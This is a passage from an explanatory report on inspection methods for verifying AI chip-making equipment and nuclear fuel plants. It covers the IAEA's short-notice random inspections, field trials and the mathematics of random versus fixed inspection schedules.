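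If most of the servers in a warehouse were replicas, as the indictment implies, almost any random sample would include one. Whether inspectors detected it would depend on how they examined the servers they picked. If they only read the stickers, p would be close to zero and a larger sample would not help.

### What a scanner check could consist of

After discussing the indictment, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors look for signs of tampering on labels, physically probe the equipment to confirm that it works, and check the company's representatives against a list of names and credentials that the company supplied beforehand. These proposals concern chips and servers, and the four checks below apply the same approach to scanners.

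**Serial number.** An inspector finds the machine and compares its serial number with the declaration. This takes minutes and would reveal an empty bay, so it would suit a large sample. But the owner could move the nameplate to a dummy or, more convincingly, to an older working scanner. Inspectors could make this harder by also reading numbers from several internal modules, which would help to reveal a stripped machine too.

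The vendor's records would show where it installed a scanner and when its engineers last worked on it, and they are valuable because the owner does not write them. They can be out of date, though, especially if the owner has sold the machine or uses another service company. Avellar and Grunewald note a similar problem with US export records for chips, which cover cumulative shipments rather than what is at a site today. The vendor's staff could also collude with the owner. The Super Micro indictment alleges similar collusion by people inside the manufacturer.

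Inspectors could ask the fab to expose a wafer while they watch, and then measure the printed features. A dummy or a stripped machine would fail this test. An older scanner with a newer one's nameplate should also fail if the pattern is too fine for it to print in one exposure. To prevent the owner from swapping in a wafer printed earlier on another machine, inspectors could mark the wafer themselves and choose at the last minute where on it the images should go. The test would interrupt production and might expose trade secrets, so inspectors would probably use it on only a few machines.

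**Exposure counter.** The machine's own log of exposures could reveal both misuse and small under-reporting, neither of which the other three checks would catch. But the log is stored on the owner's equipment, so the owner could edit it, reset it or replace the computer that holds it. The IAEA handles this problem with authentication measures, which assure inspectors that data are genuine and come from a particular instrument. It also measures reactor activity independently, for example by calculating a research reactor's power from the temperature and flow of its coolant. Inspectors might similarly compare a scanner's log with its electricity use, although how closely the two track each other would need testing.

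These checks fit the IAEA's nested approach, with inspectors checking serial numbers on many machines and doing test runs on a few. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar division for chips, in which inspectors would screen by serial number and then confirm a chip's identity by having it respond using a secret key built into the hardware. A scanner would need an equivalent, such as a sealed module with its own key. One of their cheaper ideas is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to an embassy within a day or two, which would not work for a machine that fills a room.

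Several checks on the same machine raise p only if an owner cannot defeat them all in the same way. Two independent checks that each miss half of all dummies would together miss a quarter. But if one insider can forge both the nameplate and the vendor record, checking both may be no better than checking one.

Scanners that are not running are the hardest to verify. The servers in the indictment were supposedly in storage, where nobody would expect to see them working, and an owner could also declare a scanner as crated for shipment or under repair. Inspectors could open the crate, check the internal modules against the vendor's records, and then seal the crate. On the next visit they would only need to check the seal, provided someone had examined the contents properly the first time.

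## How do short-notice random inspections cover a fuel fabrication plant?

Seals and samples work best on items that stay in place, but most items in a fuel fabrication plant are passing through. Uranium arrives in cylinders of uranium hexafluoride (UF6), workers turn it into powder, pellets and fuel rods, and finished assemblies leave for reactors. A sample drawn on one day covers only what is in the plant that day, so inspectors would have to be there almost all the time to check every receipt and shipment.

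The IAEA uses short-notice random inspections (SNRIs) to cover the flow of material through a fuel fabrication plant. The plant's operator commits to a record of every item before knowing whether inspectors will come, and keeps the item on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive on a few random dates and check a sample of what is there. If the operator follows the rules, those visits support a conclusion about the whole year's flow.

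### Why a yearly inventory check is not enough

Inspectors usually verify a fabrication plant's full inventory once a year, according to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017). They compare it with the stock expected from the plant's records, which is last year's stock plus receipts minus shipments. An owner who misreports receipts or shipments can still have records that match the inventory. If twenty cylinders arrive and the owner records nineteen, the inventory check won't show that the twentieth is missing, because it was never in the records. If the owner ships a dummy assembly as a genuine one, the dummy has left before anyone counts the stock.

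The flows are also large. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 assemblies a year like those in the earlier fuel store example, each holding 18.4 kg of uranium-235. One significant quantity, 75 kg, is about 0.4% of the uranium-235 in that yearly output.

An owner could also move items between plants so that inspectors count them twice, which is called borrowing. Inspecting all the plants at the same time prevents this. In the 1980s Canada tried a "zone approach", which treats a group of plants as a single unit. Inspectors stopped checking transfers between the plants and took all the inventories at nearly the same time. Sanborn and Lu report in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection* that this took about 8 extra inspection days a year, whereas checking the transfers would have taken between 250 and 1,000. But inspectors have to coordinate many sites and need access to every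 plant in the zone.

### From enrichment plants to fuel plants

The first formal scheme for random inspections was designed for centrifuge enrichment plants rather than fuel fabrication plants. In 1983 the negotiators of the Hexapartite Safeguards Project agreed on "limited frequency unannounced access". Inspectors needed to see the machines because a plant that makes low enriched uranium could rearrange its centrifuges to produce highly enriched uranium, but operators wanted to protect the technology. As a compromise, inspectors could enter the centrifuge hall at short notice, on average 4 to 12 times a year, depending on the plant and on how long its operator would need to modify the equipment and make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

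On these visits, inspectors look for a change that takes time to make. A cylinder of uranium can leave a plant much faster than an operator can rearrange a centrifuge hall. In 1984 Gordon and Sanborn adapted the idea to cylinders in *Approach to IAEA material-balance verification with intermittent inspection*, a plan for an enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The plant was to ship all its output to American sites that were not eligible for IAEA inspection, so inspectors could not have checked the cylinders at their destination.

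Under their scheme, the operator would irrevocably declare each cylinder's contents to a "mailbox" and then hold the cylinder for an agreed period, its residence time. The inspectorate would list possible inspection dates, close enough together that every cylinder would be on site for at least one of them, and then choose the actual dates at random from the list.

### A visit, step by step

The IAEA tested these steps in 1993 at a Westinghouse fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) describes the mailbox as a desktop computer and keyboard sealed inside an aluminium box, with one opening for a floppy disk drive and another for cables. Every working day, plant staff inserted a diskette listing new items, corrections and departures, and the computer dated each entry. The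 staff also faxed the data to Vienna.

A cylinder's residence time began when it arrived and ended when workers connected it to the process. An assembly's residence time ran from completion to packing. The IAEA planned on a residence time of seven days for the first months of the test and four days for July and August.

Inspectors arrived unannounced, in most cases straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office, according to the 1995 paper *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*. They unsealed the box and copied the entries made since the previous visit. Software on a portable computer used these and the stock from that visit to work out what should now be on site, and highlighted the items still available for checking. The inspectors then drew a random sample from these.

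The inspectors also asked for the plant's own stock list, which took staff about an hour and a quarter to produce. They counted the items in the cylinder yard and the assembly store, read their tags, and compared the results with the list and the mailbox data. They put temporary seals on the items they had selected, because most of the measurements took place on the following days. Each inspection lasted two or three days.

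The mailbox matters because an owner who wants to remove uranium from an assembly has to choose what to declare before knowing whether anyone will check. If the owner declares the assembly as full, inspectors may pick it and find uranium missing. If the owner leaves it off the list, inspectors may find it undeclared in the store.

### Why a few visits can cover weeks that nobody saw

The reasoning is the same as for a random sample of stored items, except that the population is everything that passes through the plant in a year. Inspectors draw the sample in two stages, picking dates first and then items. An item that left during an unvisited week still had a chance of being sampled, because inspectors could have picked that week.

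Fishbone and colleagues list three conditions for this inference. Every item must be available for selection, so its residence time must include at least one possible inspection date. The operator must declare each item's contents before knowing which items inspectors will verify. Once the operator learns which items were selected, they must not change those items before measurement. If the operator can violate any of these conditions, the sample supports conclusions only about the items that inspectors saw.

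Suppose a plant finishes 20 assemblies a week for 50 weeks and stores each for one week. If inspectors visit once in each of 10 randomly chosen weeks, each assembly has a 20% chance of being in the store during an inspection. If they check all 20 assemblies each time, they examine 200 of the 1,000 made that year.

An owner who wants 75 kg of uranium-235 has to empty about five assemblies. The table shows the chance of detecting this under three inspection plans, assuming inspectors recognise every false assembly they check.

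| Inspection plan | Five false assemblies in five different weeks | All five in the same week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 visits, checking all 20 assemblies | 69% | 20% |
| 10 visits, checking 5 of the 20 | 23% | 16% |
| 40 visits, checking 5 of the 20 | 67% | 65% |

If the owner spreads the theft over the year, 10 thorough visits do about as well as a simple random sample of 200 from the year's 1,000 assemblies, which would have a 67% chance of including a false one. The owner does much better by falsifying all five assemblies in one week. Inspectors can then detect the theft only if they choose that week, so their chance cannot exceed 20% however many assemblies they check.

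The first and third plans both involve 200 checks. Spreading them over 40 visits protects far better against a theft concentrated in one week, but 40 visits a year is close to the constant presence that the IAEA was trying to avoid. Each visit also adds travel and instrument setup costs, which pushes inspectors towards fewer, longer visits.

If visits were announced, an owner could avoid the inspection weeks and have no chance of being detected. Fishbone and colleagues argue on similar grounds that random visits, even with a small detection probability, are more effective than an equal number of scheduled visits that leave part of the flow uncovered.

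The IAEA's glossary describes SNRIs as giving "100% verification coverage" of domestic transfers, which means that every transfer has some chance of selection, though that chance may be low.

### Three trials

The first trial took place at a General Electric fuel plant in the United States in 1989 and 1990. Inspectors gave two hours' notice, which, according to Sanborn and Lu, meant solving several practical problems. The inspectors measured incoming UF6 and the powder and pellets that the plant shipped. They could not measure complete fuel assemblies, so they measured rods and followed them as far as possible during assembly.

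The random schedule was designed to give every item in the flow some chance of inspection. But the trial had no full mailbox, in which the operator commits to its records before learning of an inspection. Without that commitment, an operator with two hours' warning could adjust the records to match whatever inspectors were about to find. The report on the trial concluded that the IAEA had not met all the conditions for short-notice random inspections and could not reach its goal of verifying the whole flow.

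The Westinghouse trial added the mailbox. Inspectors made eight visits between March and August 1993, and the computer recorded about 2,700 transactions involving roughly 1,000 assemblies. For assemblies made after February, staff entered about 80% of declarations one day after the event and about 15% three days after. The three-day delays occurred mostly because nobody submitted data at weekends. Staff declared completion and packing on the same day for only about ten assemblies, which would have left inspectors no time to check them.

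Residence times were a bigger problem. The plant packed about 20% of the assemblies within four days and about 40% within seven, so the planned periods were not reliable minimums. Fishbone and colleagues attribute this to the plant's operational needs. Inspectors also found discrepancies between the mailbox, the stock list and the actual items. The causes included data errors, inaccessible items, software limitations and the plant's continued operation during the count. Inspectors needed source documents and explanations from staff to resolve the discrepancies.

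Inspectors measured only a small sample of the assemblies. The store held about 160 assemblies during a typical visit, and about 24 of them were still within the planned residence time. Inspectors identified those 24 by their tags, checked about three for gamma radiation and measured about two with a neutron collar, an instrument that fits around an assembly and measures its uranium-235.

Fishbone and colleagues concluded that the mailbox and unannounced visits were feasible at a large plant. That conclusion is well supported because staff and inspectors used both for six months. The test was not designed to measure how often inspectors would catch a cheating owner.

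The third trial, at the ABB Atom plant in Sweden in 1995 and 1996, handled residence time differently. The operator declared its activities a week ahead, and inspectors could check almost all the material in the plant, apart from scrap and waste. They grouped the material by "project", a fixed batch for one customer, instead of checking only incoming cylinders and outgoing assemblies. An assembly that left quickly was therefore less of a problem, because inspectors could have checked its batch at an earlier stage. They could reach the process area within 30 minutes.

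Grouping by project created a new weakness, because an owner could replace material in one project with material from another. The inspectors relied mainly on laboratory analysis of samples, and according to the trial report they lacked the resources for an adequate chance of detecting defects. The report still called the approach cost-effective and said that the operator favoured it. Sanborn and Lu describe this conclusion as very optimistic. The trial is good evidence that inspectors can gain access quickly and that an operator can accept the system, but it included too few checks to meet its detection goal, so it cannot establish that the method is cost-effective.

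### How short stays weaken the plan

Murphey, Emeigh and Lessler anticipated some of these difficulties in *Some remarks relating to Short Notice Random Inspection (SNRI)* (1991). They reviewed the conditions on which the 1984 scheme's detection probabilities depend and pointed out that real plants might not meet them, for example because items leave too soon. They also argued that planners need to consider strategies such as substitution, in which the owner replaces a false item with a genuine one. Sanborn, who had helped design the scheme, and Lu later acknowledged that the field trials had confirmed the problem with short residence times.

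Whether an owner can substitute items depends on how much time they have between learning of an inspection and losing control of the items. At Westinghouse, inspectors took about three hours on average after arriving to identify the assemblies they would verify, which might have been long enough for an owner with genuine spares nearby to make a swap. Short notice therefore helps only if inspectors also secure the items quickly, and two hours' notice is short enough only if a swap takes more than two hours.

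In 1993, Lu, Teichmann and Lu at Brookhaven National Laboratory studied how the time items stay at a plant affects the detection probability of random inspections. Their paper for the IAEA's 1994 safeguards symposium, *Detection probabilities for random inspection in variable flow situations*, used realistic schedules for receipts and shipments instead of assuming a steady flow in which every item stays for the same time. They calculated the achievable detection probability for several inspection strategies and compared the results with existing practice. They showed that this probability depends jointly on how long items stay, how often inspectors come and how much they check, so a plant where items leave quickly needs more inspections to reach the same probability.

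Suppose inspectors can arrive on any day in a 183-day period and choose the date of each visit independently. The table gives the chance that a particular assembly is on site during at least one visit.

| Days on site | 4 visits | 8 visits | 16 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 4 | 8% | 16% | 30% |
| 7 | 14% | 27% | 46% |
| 14 | 27% | 47% | 72% |

Doubling the time assemblies stay on site raises the chance slightly more than doubling the number of visits. Eight visits and a two-week hold give a 47% chance, compared with 46% for sixteen visits and a one-week hold. The inspectorate pays for extra visits, while the plant pays for extra storage. Westinghouse completed between five and six assemblies a day, so a two-week hold would have required space for about 77.

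The average residence time can overstate the chance of detection, because the owner decides which assemblies to falsify. If the plant may pack some assemblies after a day, the owner will falsify those, and eight visits give only a 4% chance that an inspector will be present. An agreement therefore needs a binding minimum residence time, or at least a rule that an assembly leaving early triggers a check elsewhere.

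Coverage is worse if inspectors can come only on a fixed list of dates. With one possible date a week, an assembly that stays for four days can arrive and leave between inspections. An owner who knows the dates can schedule such assemblies to avoid them, leaving inspectors no chance of seeing one even if they come on every date.

Applying the Westinghouse averages to the earlier theft gives a rough idea of the protection from a similar effort. If an owner emptied five assemblies at about the same time and held them for seven days, there would be about a 27% chance that one of the eight visits fell in that week. Inspectors who measured 5 of the 24 available assemblies would have about a 73% chance of including at least one of the emptied ones. The combined chance of detection is a little under 20%, close to the lowest of the IAEA's usual verification levels. This assumes that the owner makes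 no substitution and that the instruments recognise every emptied assembly.

### Notice and legal authority

The IAEA's right to inspect most countries comes from comprehensive safeguards agreements based on a 1972 model text. The table summarises the notice rules in the IAEA's glossary, including those in the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

| Type of access | Minimum notice to the state |
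|---|---|
| Routine inspection of plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
| Routine inspection of other plants | One week |
| Unannounced routine inspection | None |
| Access under the Additional Protocol | 24 hours |
| Access under the Additional Protocol to another place on a site during an inspection or design check there | 2 hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |

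A plant making low enriched fuel normally gets a week's notice of a routine inspection. The glossary calls any routine inspection with less than the standard notice a "short notice inspection" and does not set a number of hours. The General Electric trial, with two hours' notice, and the Westinghouse trial, with none, both easily meet this definition.

Paragraph 84 of the 1972 text allows the IAEA to carry out a portion of its routine inspections unannounced, "as a supplementary measure" and on the principle of random sampling. During its 93+2 reform programme in the 1990s, the IAEA concluded that this authority covered no-notice inspections at strategic points, which are locations in a declared plant that the IAEA and the state agree on beforehand. A routine inspection does not give inspectors access to the whole plant, even when it is unannounced.

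The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1990 review conference invited the IAEA to consider randomised inspections. In its inspection criteria for 1991 to 1995, the IAEA then accepted them for checking flows at fabrication plants and for ruling out borrowing.

The agreements also limit total inspection effort. For a plant handling low enriched uranium, the maximum is 100 person-days a year plus 0.4 for every "effective kilogram", which is the uranium's weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment. A plant making 1,000 assemblies a year, each with 460 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, would have a ceiling of about 394 person-days. Having one inspector there every working day would use well over half of that, before counting the yearly inventory check, which may need a team.

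### Current practice

SNRIs have become typical for verifying receipts at plants that make fuel from depleted, natural or low enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's 2017 guide. Inspectors may also check flows during periodic visits between the yearly inventories. The operator normally reports receipts and shipments on the day they happen, and the two sides agree on a minimum time before the plant may use new material. When they arrive, inspectors announce which items they have selected. They can then count and weigh the items, take radiation measurements, collect samples for a laboratory and compare the sender's and receiver's records.

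The guide advises designers to provide enough separate storage for items waiting out their residence time. It also recommends a shielded measuring area away from electrically noisy equipment such as arc welders, because otherwise the plant might have to stop moving nuclear material while inspectors take readings. A plant can reduce these burdens by planning for them before construction, whereas the Westinghouse trial had to fit into an existing plant.

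The mailbox has also become more flexible. The IAEA, the national or regional authority and the operator agree on its contents case by case, and a fuel plant might send daily data on material in process as well as on receipts, products and shipments. These entries give inspectors the operator's version of events before a visit. The state must still send its formal accounts to the IAEA, but those arrive too late for this purpose because the state has up to 30 days after the end of a month to report that month's changes.

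The IAEA may use short-notice random inspections instead of simultaneous inspections to guard against borrowing between fabrication plants, and at other facilities where it wants visits to be unpredictable. The method suits any plant whose declared items stay on site long enough for inspectors to check them. Scanners meet this condition far more easily than the wafers they process.

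## Do random inspection dates work better than a fixed schedule?

Inspections at a fuel plant have to be unpredictable because most items leave between inventories. Material in a store stays in place, so inspectors can find a theft there on almost any later visit. The visit dates mainly affect how soon they find it, and random dates don't always lead to earlier detection. Random dates help most when inspectors cannot visit often enough to meet their deadline for detection, or when a violation leaves traces for only a short time.

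### Timeliness and interim inspections

An annual inventory would eventually reveal missing plutonium, but by then the owner might have built a weapon. The IAEA therefore tries to find a diversion before the owner could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, an aim it calls timeliness. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission, gives a deadline of three months for spent reactor fuel and 7 to 10 days for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. For natural uranium the deadline is a year, so the annual inventory is enough.

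Shorter deadlines lead to interim inspections, which are visits between annual inventories. A three-month deadline means three such visits between inventories, and a one-month deadline means eleven. Avenhaus and Canty (1996) write in *Interim Inspection* that these visits generally demand too much of travel budgets and staff, and they looked for schedules that would shorten the average time to detection within those limits.

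The German spent fuel stores in the study by Avenhaus and Krieger each hold about 80 to 190 sealed casks, and a single cask contains far more plutonium than one SQ. The goal number is therefore 1, and the chance of finding a broken seal is the fraction of seals that inspectors check. Each seal takes about five minutes to check, but an inspector on a one-day visit has only two or three hours in the store, which is enough for 24 to 36 seals. In a store with 100 casks, one inspector would have roughly a one in three chance, at best, of finding the broken seal.

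### One visit, three possible dates

The case for random dates is easiest to see with a single interim inspection. Suppose a store's inventory is taken at the start and end of the year, and inspectors can visit once in between, after three, six or nine months. They always detect a theft that has already happened. The table shows how many months a theft would go undetected.

| Theft takes place | Visit at month 3 | Visit at month 6 | Visit at month 9 |
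|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the year | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Just after month 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Just after month 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Just after month 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If inspectors always come at month 6, an owner who knows this can steal at the start of the year or just after the visit and have six months before detection either way. Suppose inspectors instead pick the date at random, with a one in three chance of month 3, one in two of month 6 and one in six of month 9. An owner who steals at the start of the year, just after month 3 or just after month 6 then has 5.5 months on average. Randomizing the date shortens the average time to detection by half a month without any extra inspection.

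The reduction in detection time depends on the probability of each date. If all three dates were equally likely, a theft at the start of the year would go undetected for six months on average, the same as with the fixed date. Inspectors do better by favouring the earlier dates, because an early theft can go undetected the longest.

The gain is larger if inspectors can come on any day. With the best random schedule that Avenhaus and Krieger found, the average falls to about 4.4 months for one visit, compared with six for a fixed visit halfway through the year. Inspectors can produce this schedule by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and visiting when a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the year has passed. No visit falls later than about seven and a half months into the year, because the year-end inventory would soon reveal any later theft. With two visits the average is about 2.6 months, compared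 with four for evenly spaced fixed visits.

### An owner who waits

All these gains depend on the owner choosing the theft date before the year begins and sticking to it. An owner who can wait does better by stealing as soon as the inspectors leave. Against the random schedule in the example, that leaves nine months if the inspectors came at month 3, six if at month 6 and three if at month 9. The average is 6.5 months, which is worse for the inspectors than the fixed date.

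No other choice of probabilities would make the random schedule better than a fixed visit at month 6. If the visit comes after t months, an owner who steals at the start of the year has t months before detection, and one who waits until just after the visit has 12 − t. The two times always add up to 12, so their averages do too, and at least one average must be six months or more. A fixed visit at month 6 keeps both at exactly six.

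Sanborn and Lu's review describes a dispute from the early 1990s that depended on whether the owner can choose when during the year to commit a violation. In 1991 Canty and Avenhaus modelled a store, such as a spent fuel pool, that inspectors could visit at the beginning of any month, but only four times a year. They gave each possible set of four dates a probability and showed that the random schedule had a shorter average detection time than periodic visits. In 1992 Sanborn analysed the same scenario but let the owner choose the moment, and found that for a wide class of schedules, inspectors could not do better than periodic visits.

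Sanborn co-wrote the review, so it is not neutral, but Avenhaus later reached much the same result. One model in his 2010 study with Krieger lets the owner decide again after each visit whether to start a theft. If inspectors can come on any day and never miss a theft, their best plan in this model is to space the visits evenly, and they could even announce the dates. A theft then takes an average of six months to detect with one visit and four months with two.

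Either assumption could be true of a real owner. Avenhaus and Krieger justify the early commitment by arguing that an owner needs time to prepare, since making a bomb takes technical equipment as well as material. But preparation only limits how early the theft can happen. An owner who is ready can usually wait a few weeks for the inspectors to leave, and inspectors cannot hide a visit from the plant. It is therefore safer to plan for an owner who is watching.

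### Finding a theft in time

Average time to detection is also a poor measure when inspectors face a deadline. If an owner needs three months to make a weapon, finding the theft after five months is little better than finding it after ten. The chance of finding the theft within those three months matters more, and random dates can raise that chance even against an owner who waits.

Suppose inspectors must find a theft within three months. Visits at the end of every quarter would always meet this deadline if inspectors recognise the theft, and no random schedule could do better. But if inspectors can make only two of the four visits and keep to a fixed schedule, the owner can steal at the start of a quarter that will end without a visit, leaving no chance of finding the theft in time.

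According to Sanborn and Lu, the best strategy in this case is to keep the four possible dates and give each the same fixed probability of a visit. If inspectors toss a coin at the end of every quarter, they make two visits a year on average and have a 50% chance of finding any theft in time. Watching earlier visits doesn't help the owner, because each toss is independent of the last.

If inspectors chose exactly two of the four dates at random, instead of tossing a coin for each, both visits would fall in the first three quarters in half of all years. An owner who had counted them would then know that nobody was coming in the fourth. Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, compare these two kinds of schedule and note that a fixed, known number of inspections has no deterrent effect once inspectors have made them all. Setting only the expected number, as the coin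 toss does, avoids this, but they warn that it may cost more. With the coin toss, inspectors would make all four visits in one year out of 16 and none in one year out of 16.

### Fewer visits, larger samples

Inspectors who come less often can check more on each visit. The chance of detecting a theft by the deadline is the chance that they come multiplied by the chance that they find it once there. They can therefore reach the same detection probability with a light inspection on every possible date or a thorough one on a few random dates. Lu and Teichmann built a general method on this trade-off in *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections*. Sanborn and Lu report that the IAEA's criteria pointed towards frequent light inspections, while random inspections tend to take less effort because every visit requires a fixed amount of work, however much is checked.

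Suppose inspectors could visit the store of 200 fuel assemblies from the earlier example at the end of each month, and wanted a 20% chance of finding a theft of five assemblies at the next opportunity. The table gives three ways to reach about 20%. In the last column, the fixed costs of one visit are assumed to equal the cost of checking 20 assemblies.

| Chance of a visit each month | Average visits a year | Assemblies checked per visit | Total checks a year | Total cost, in checks |
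|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 9 | 108 | 348 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 26 | about 125 | about 221 |
| 22% | 2.6 | 74 | about 195 | about 248 |

Thorough inspections require more checks in total, because each additional check on the same visit adds less to the chance of detection. They also require fewer visits, which lowers fixed costs, and in this example the middle plan is cheapest. The plan with the fewest visits would be cheapest if a visit cost as much as 100 checks, and monthly visits would be cheapest if visits cost nothing beyond the checks.

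Thorough visits make even more sense at a spent fuel store, because one broken seal is enough for a theft and each additional seal checked adds equally to the chance of detection. In the model where the owner watches and waits, Avenhaus and Krieger found that one visit checking 78 of 100 seals gave the same average detection time, about 6.7 months, as two visits checking 39 each. In general, their formulas give an average of 12/(1 + kd) months for k visits that each have a chance d of finding the theft. Splitting the same number of checks over more visits leaves kd unchanged and only adds travel. Against an owner who commits in advance, fewer visits do better still. One random visit checking 84 seals gave the same six-month average as three quarterly visits checking 46 each, or 138 in total. But checking 84 seals would take seven hours in the store, and one inspector can work there only two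 or three hours a day.

Lu and Teichmann's savings estimates were preliminary. In *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time*, Lu extended the approach to visits that can begin at any moment and estimated that inspectors could still save significant effort. The extension keeps the IAEA's deadlines and does not rely on average detection times, so it avoids the main weakness of the 1991 result.

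### Violations that leave temporary traces

A stolen cask will still be missing when inspectors arrive, but some violations can be undone before then. For example, an enrichment plant could produce highly enriched uranium for a few weeks and then return its centrifuges to their original setup. To catch this, inspectors have to arrive while there are still traces to find.

Suppose inspectors make λ visits a year on average, and a visit is equally likely at any moment, whatever has happened before. Divide the year into m short slots, each with a probability λ/m of a visit. A period of T years contains mT slots, so the chance that none of them brings a visit is (1 − λ/m)^(mT). As the slots get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT), and the chance of at least one visit during the period is:

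1 − exp(−λT)

Here T is how long after a violation starts inspectors could still recognise its traces. The table shows the result for three visit rates. Four and twelve visits a year are the ends of the range for centrifuge halls.

| Traces last | 1 visit a year | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 7 days | 2% | 7% | 21% |
| 30 days | 8% | 28% | 63% |
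| 90 days | 22% | 63% | 95% |

Making traces last three times as long has the same effect as making three times as many visits. Cameras, tamper-evident seals and protected logs can all make traces last longer, and they may cost less than sending inspectors more often. If traces last 30 days, a 90% chance of a visit before they disappear would require 28 visits a year.

These figures assume that inspectors who arrive in time always recognise the violation. If they recognise it only half the time, λ should count only half the visits, so twelve visits a year give the same protection as six perfect ones.

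Random inspection dates work better than a fixed schedule against quick violations that the owner can time between visits, but worse against slow ones. If inspectors come every 30 days on dates the owner knows, they will always see traces that last 30 days or more. By the formula, twelve random visits a year would catch 30-day traces only 63% of the time. But if the traces last a week, the owner can start just after one visit and clean up before the next, so the fixed schedule has no chance of detecting them, compared with 21% for random visits.

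### Choosing among random schedules

The best way to randomize a schedule depends on T. With an average of two visits a year and traces that last a full quarter, tossing a coin at the end of each quarter to decide whether to visit gives a 50% chance of detection. Visits that can come at any moment give only 39%, because they sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. But if the traces last 80 days, an owner who knows the four possible dates can fit the violation and its traces between two of them. The coin toss then has no chance of detecting it, while visits at any moment still have about a 35% chance.

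*Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) addresses this choice for the IAEA. The team came from the IAEA, the Jülich research centre in Germany and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. For any random-inspection model, they derive the chance that a facility receives at least one visit in a year and the chance that inspectors detect misuse within T days of its start, where T is again how long signs of misuse last at the facility.

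They recommend the model with the highest detection probability unless the inspectorate has other constraints, such as a limit on the number of inspections or a wish for maximum unpredictability. Choosing a model is harder than adjusting a single number because planners have to compare whole families of schedules. A software prototype, TRIPS (Tool for Random Inspection Planning in Safeguards), is meant to help them.

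The best schedule in theory can be awkward to carry out. In the European Union, IAEA inspectors often work alongside those of Euratom, the regional inspectorate, which visits on its own regular dates. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that completely random IAEA dates would make joint visits difficult, and suggest using the nearest practical date instead, although this gives up some of the theoretical advantage.

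Short notice can also replace complete surprise if something else monitors the site until inspectors arrive. For German spent fuel stores, the IAEA proposed 24 hours' notice for its random interim inspections (RIIs), which are visits on randomly chosen dates between annual inventories. The notice would give Euratom's staff time to join the inspectors, and cameras would record the store until they arrived.

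### A plutonium fuel plant in Japan

Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai offers a detailed comparison of scheduled and random visits. It makes fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides for two experimental reactors, Joyo and Monju. The deadline for detecting a theft of plutonium oxide is one month, so inspectors made 11 scheduled interim inspections a year as well as the annual inventory. Each interim inspection took two days and 14 person-days of inspection (PDI).

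The visits also burdened the plant. According to Nagatani, Asano and colleagues, in *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, the operator stopped production for 22 days a year and spent more than twice as many person-days supporting the inspections as inspectors spent carrying them out. Nagatani and colleagues worked for the operator, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which wanted to reduce that burden.

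In 2004 the IAEA concluded that it had found no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activities in Japan and began to relax some of its rules there. It extended the deadline for spent fuel from three months to a year, but kept one month for the plutonium plant because plutonium is much closer to weapons use. The operator therefore proposed a way to meet the one-month deadline with less effort, which Asano, Takahashi and colleagues describe in *Integrated Safeguards (IS) for MOX Fuel Facilities*.

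| | Scheduled interim inspections | Planned random interim inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 11 | Fewer than 10 |
| Effort per visit | 14 PDI over two days | 2 PDI in one day |
| Effort a year | 154 PDI | About 20 PDI |
| Notice | Date known in advance | 30 minutes |
| Area checked | Whole plant | Randomly chosen area |
| Production | Stops | Continues |

Nearly all of this saving comes from making the visits lighter, and very little comes from randomizing their dates. If inspectors had kept all 11 visits but spent only 2 PDI on each, the total would have been 22 PDI. Lu and Teichmann had the opposite approach in mind, with a few thorough inspections.

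The visits could be lighter because instruments and records replaced much of the inspectors' work. Detectors built into the plant's transfer system already measured each canister of plutonium powder as it entered or left the store, and cameras recorded its number. The plan extended remote monitoring to the whole plant. The operator would also declare its material data about once a week instead of once a month, and inspectors would use the data to update a running balance of the plutonium (near-real-time accountancy). On a random visit, inspectors would then mainly check that these records were correct.

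The same formula gives a rough estimate of how well the visits could work without that support. Ten random visits a year give a 57% chance that inspectors come within a month after a theft. If each visit covered one of the plant's three main areas, chosen with equal probability, the chance of checking the right area in time would fall to 24%, before allowing for missed items. Under the scheduled system, inspectors covered the whole plant every month, though their measurements aimed for only a 20% chance of detection.

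Inspections had to fit around the plant's work. Inspectors would give notice at 8:30, half an hour before workers began moving material. Within 20 minutes, the operator would supply an item list and identify anything due to enter a glove box (a sealed cabinet where workers handle plutonium) that day. Inspectors would choose their sample by 9:00 and check the items due for a glove box first, so that work on them could start soon. If they chose an item already in a glove box, portable cameras would monitor the box until the work was finished. This procedure would recover the 22 lost days, about a month of normal production.

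### From the plan to practice

The IAEA preferred to treat the whole Tokai site as a unit, including a reprocessing plant and a plant that converts plutonium solution into powder, and began a three-year trial of this approach in 2008. *The site approach*, by Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues, describes how the trial divided the site into sectors, each holding one form of material. Instruments or resident inspectors checked nearly all the material crossing between sectors. Inspectors also visited the sectors at random, with access within about two hours, and the IAEA expected to make 30 to 36 of these visits a year across the site.

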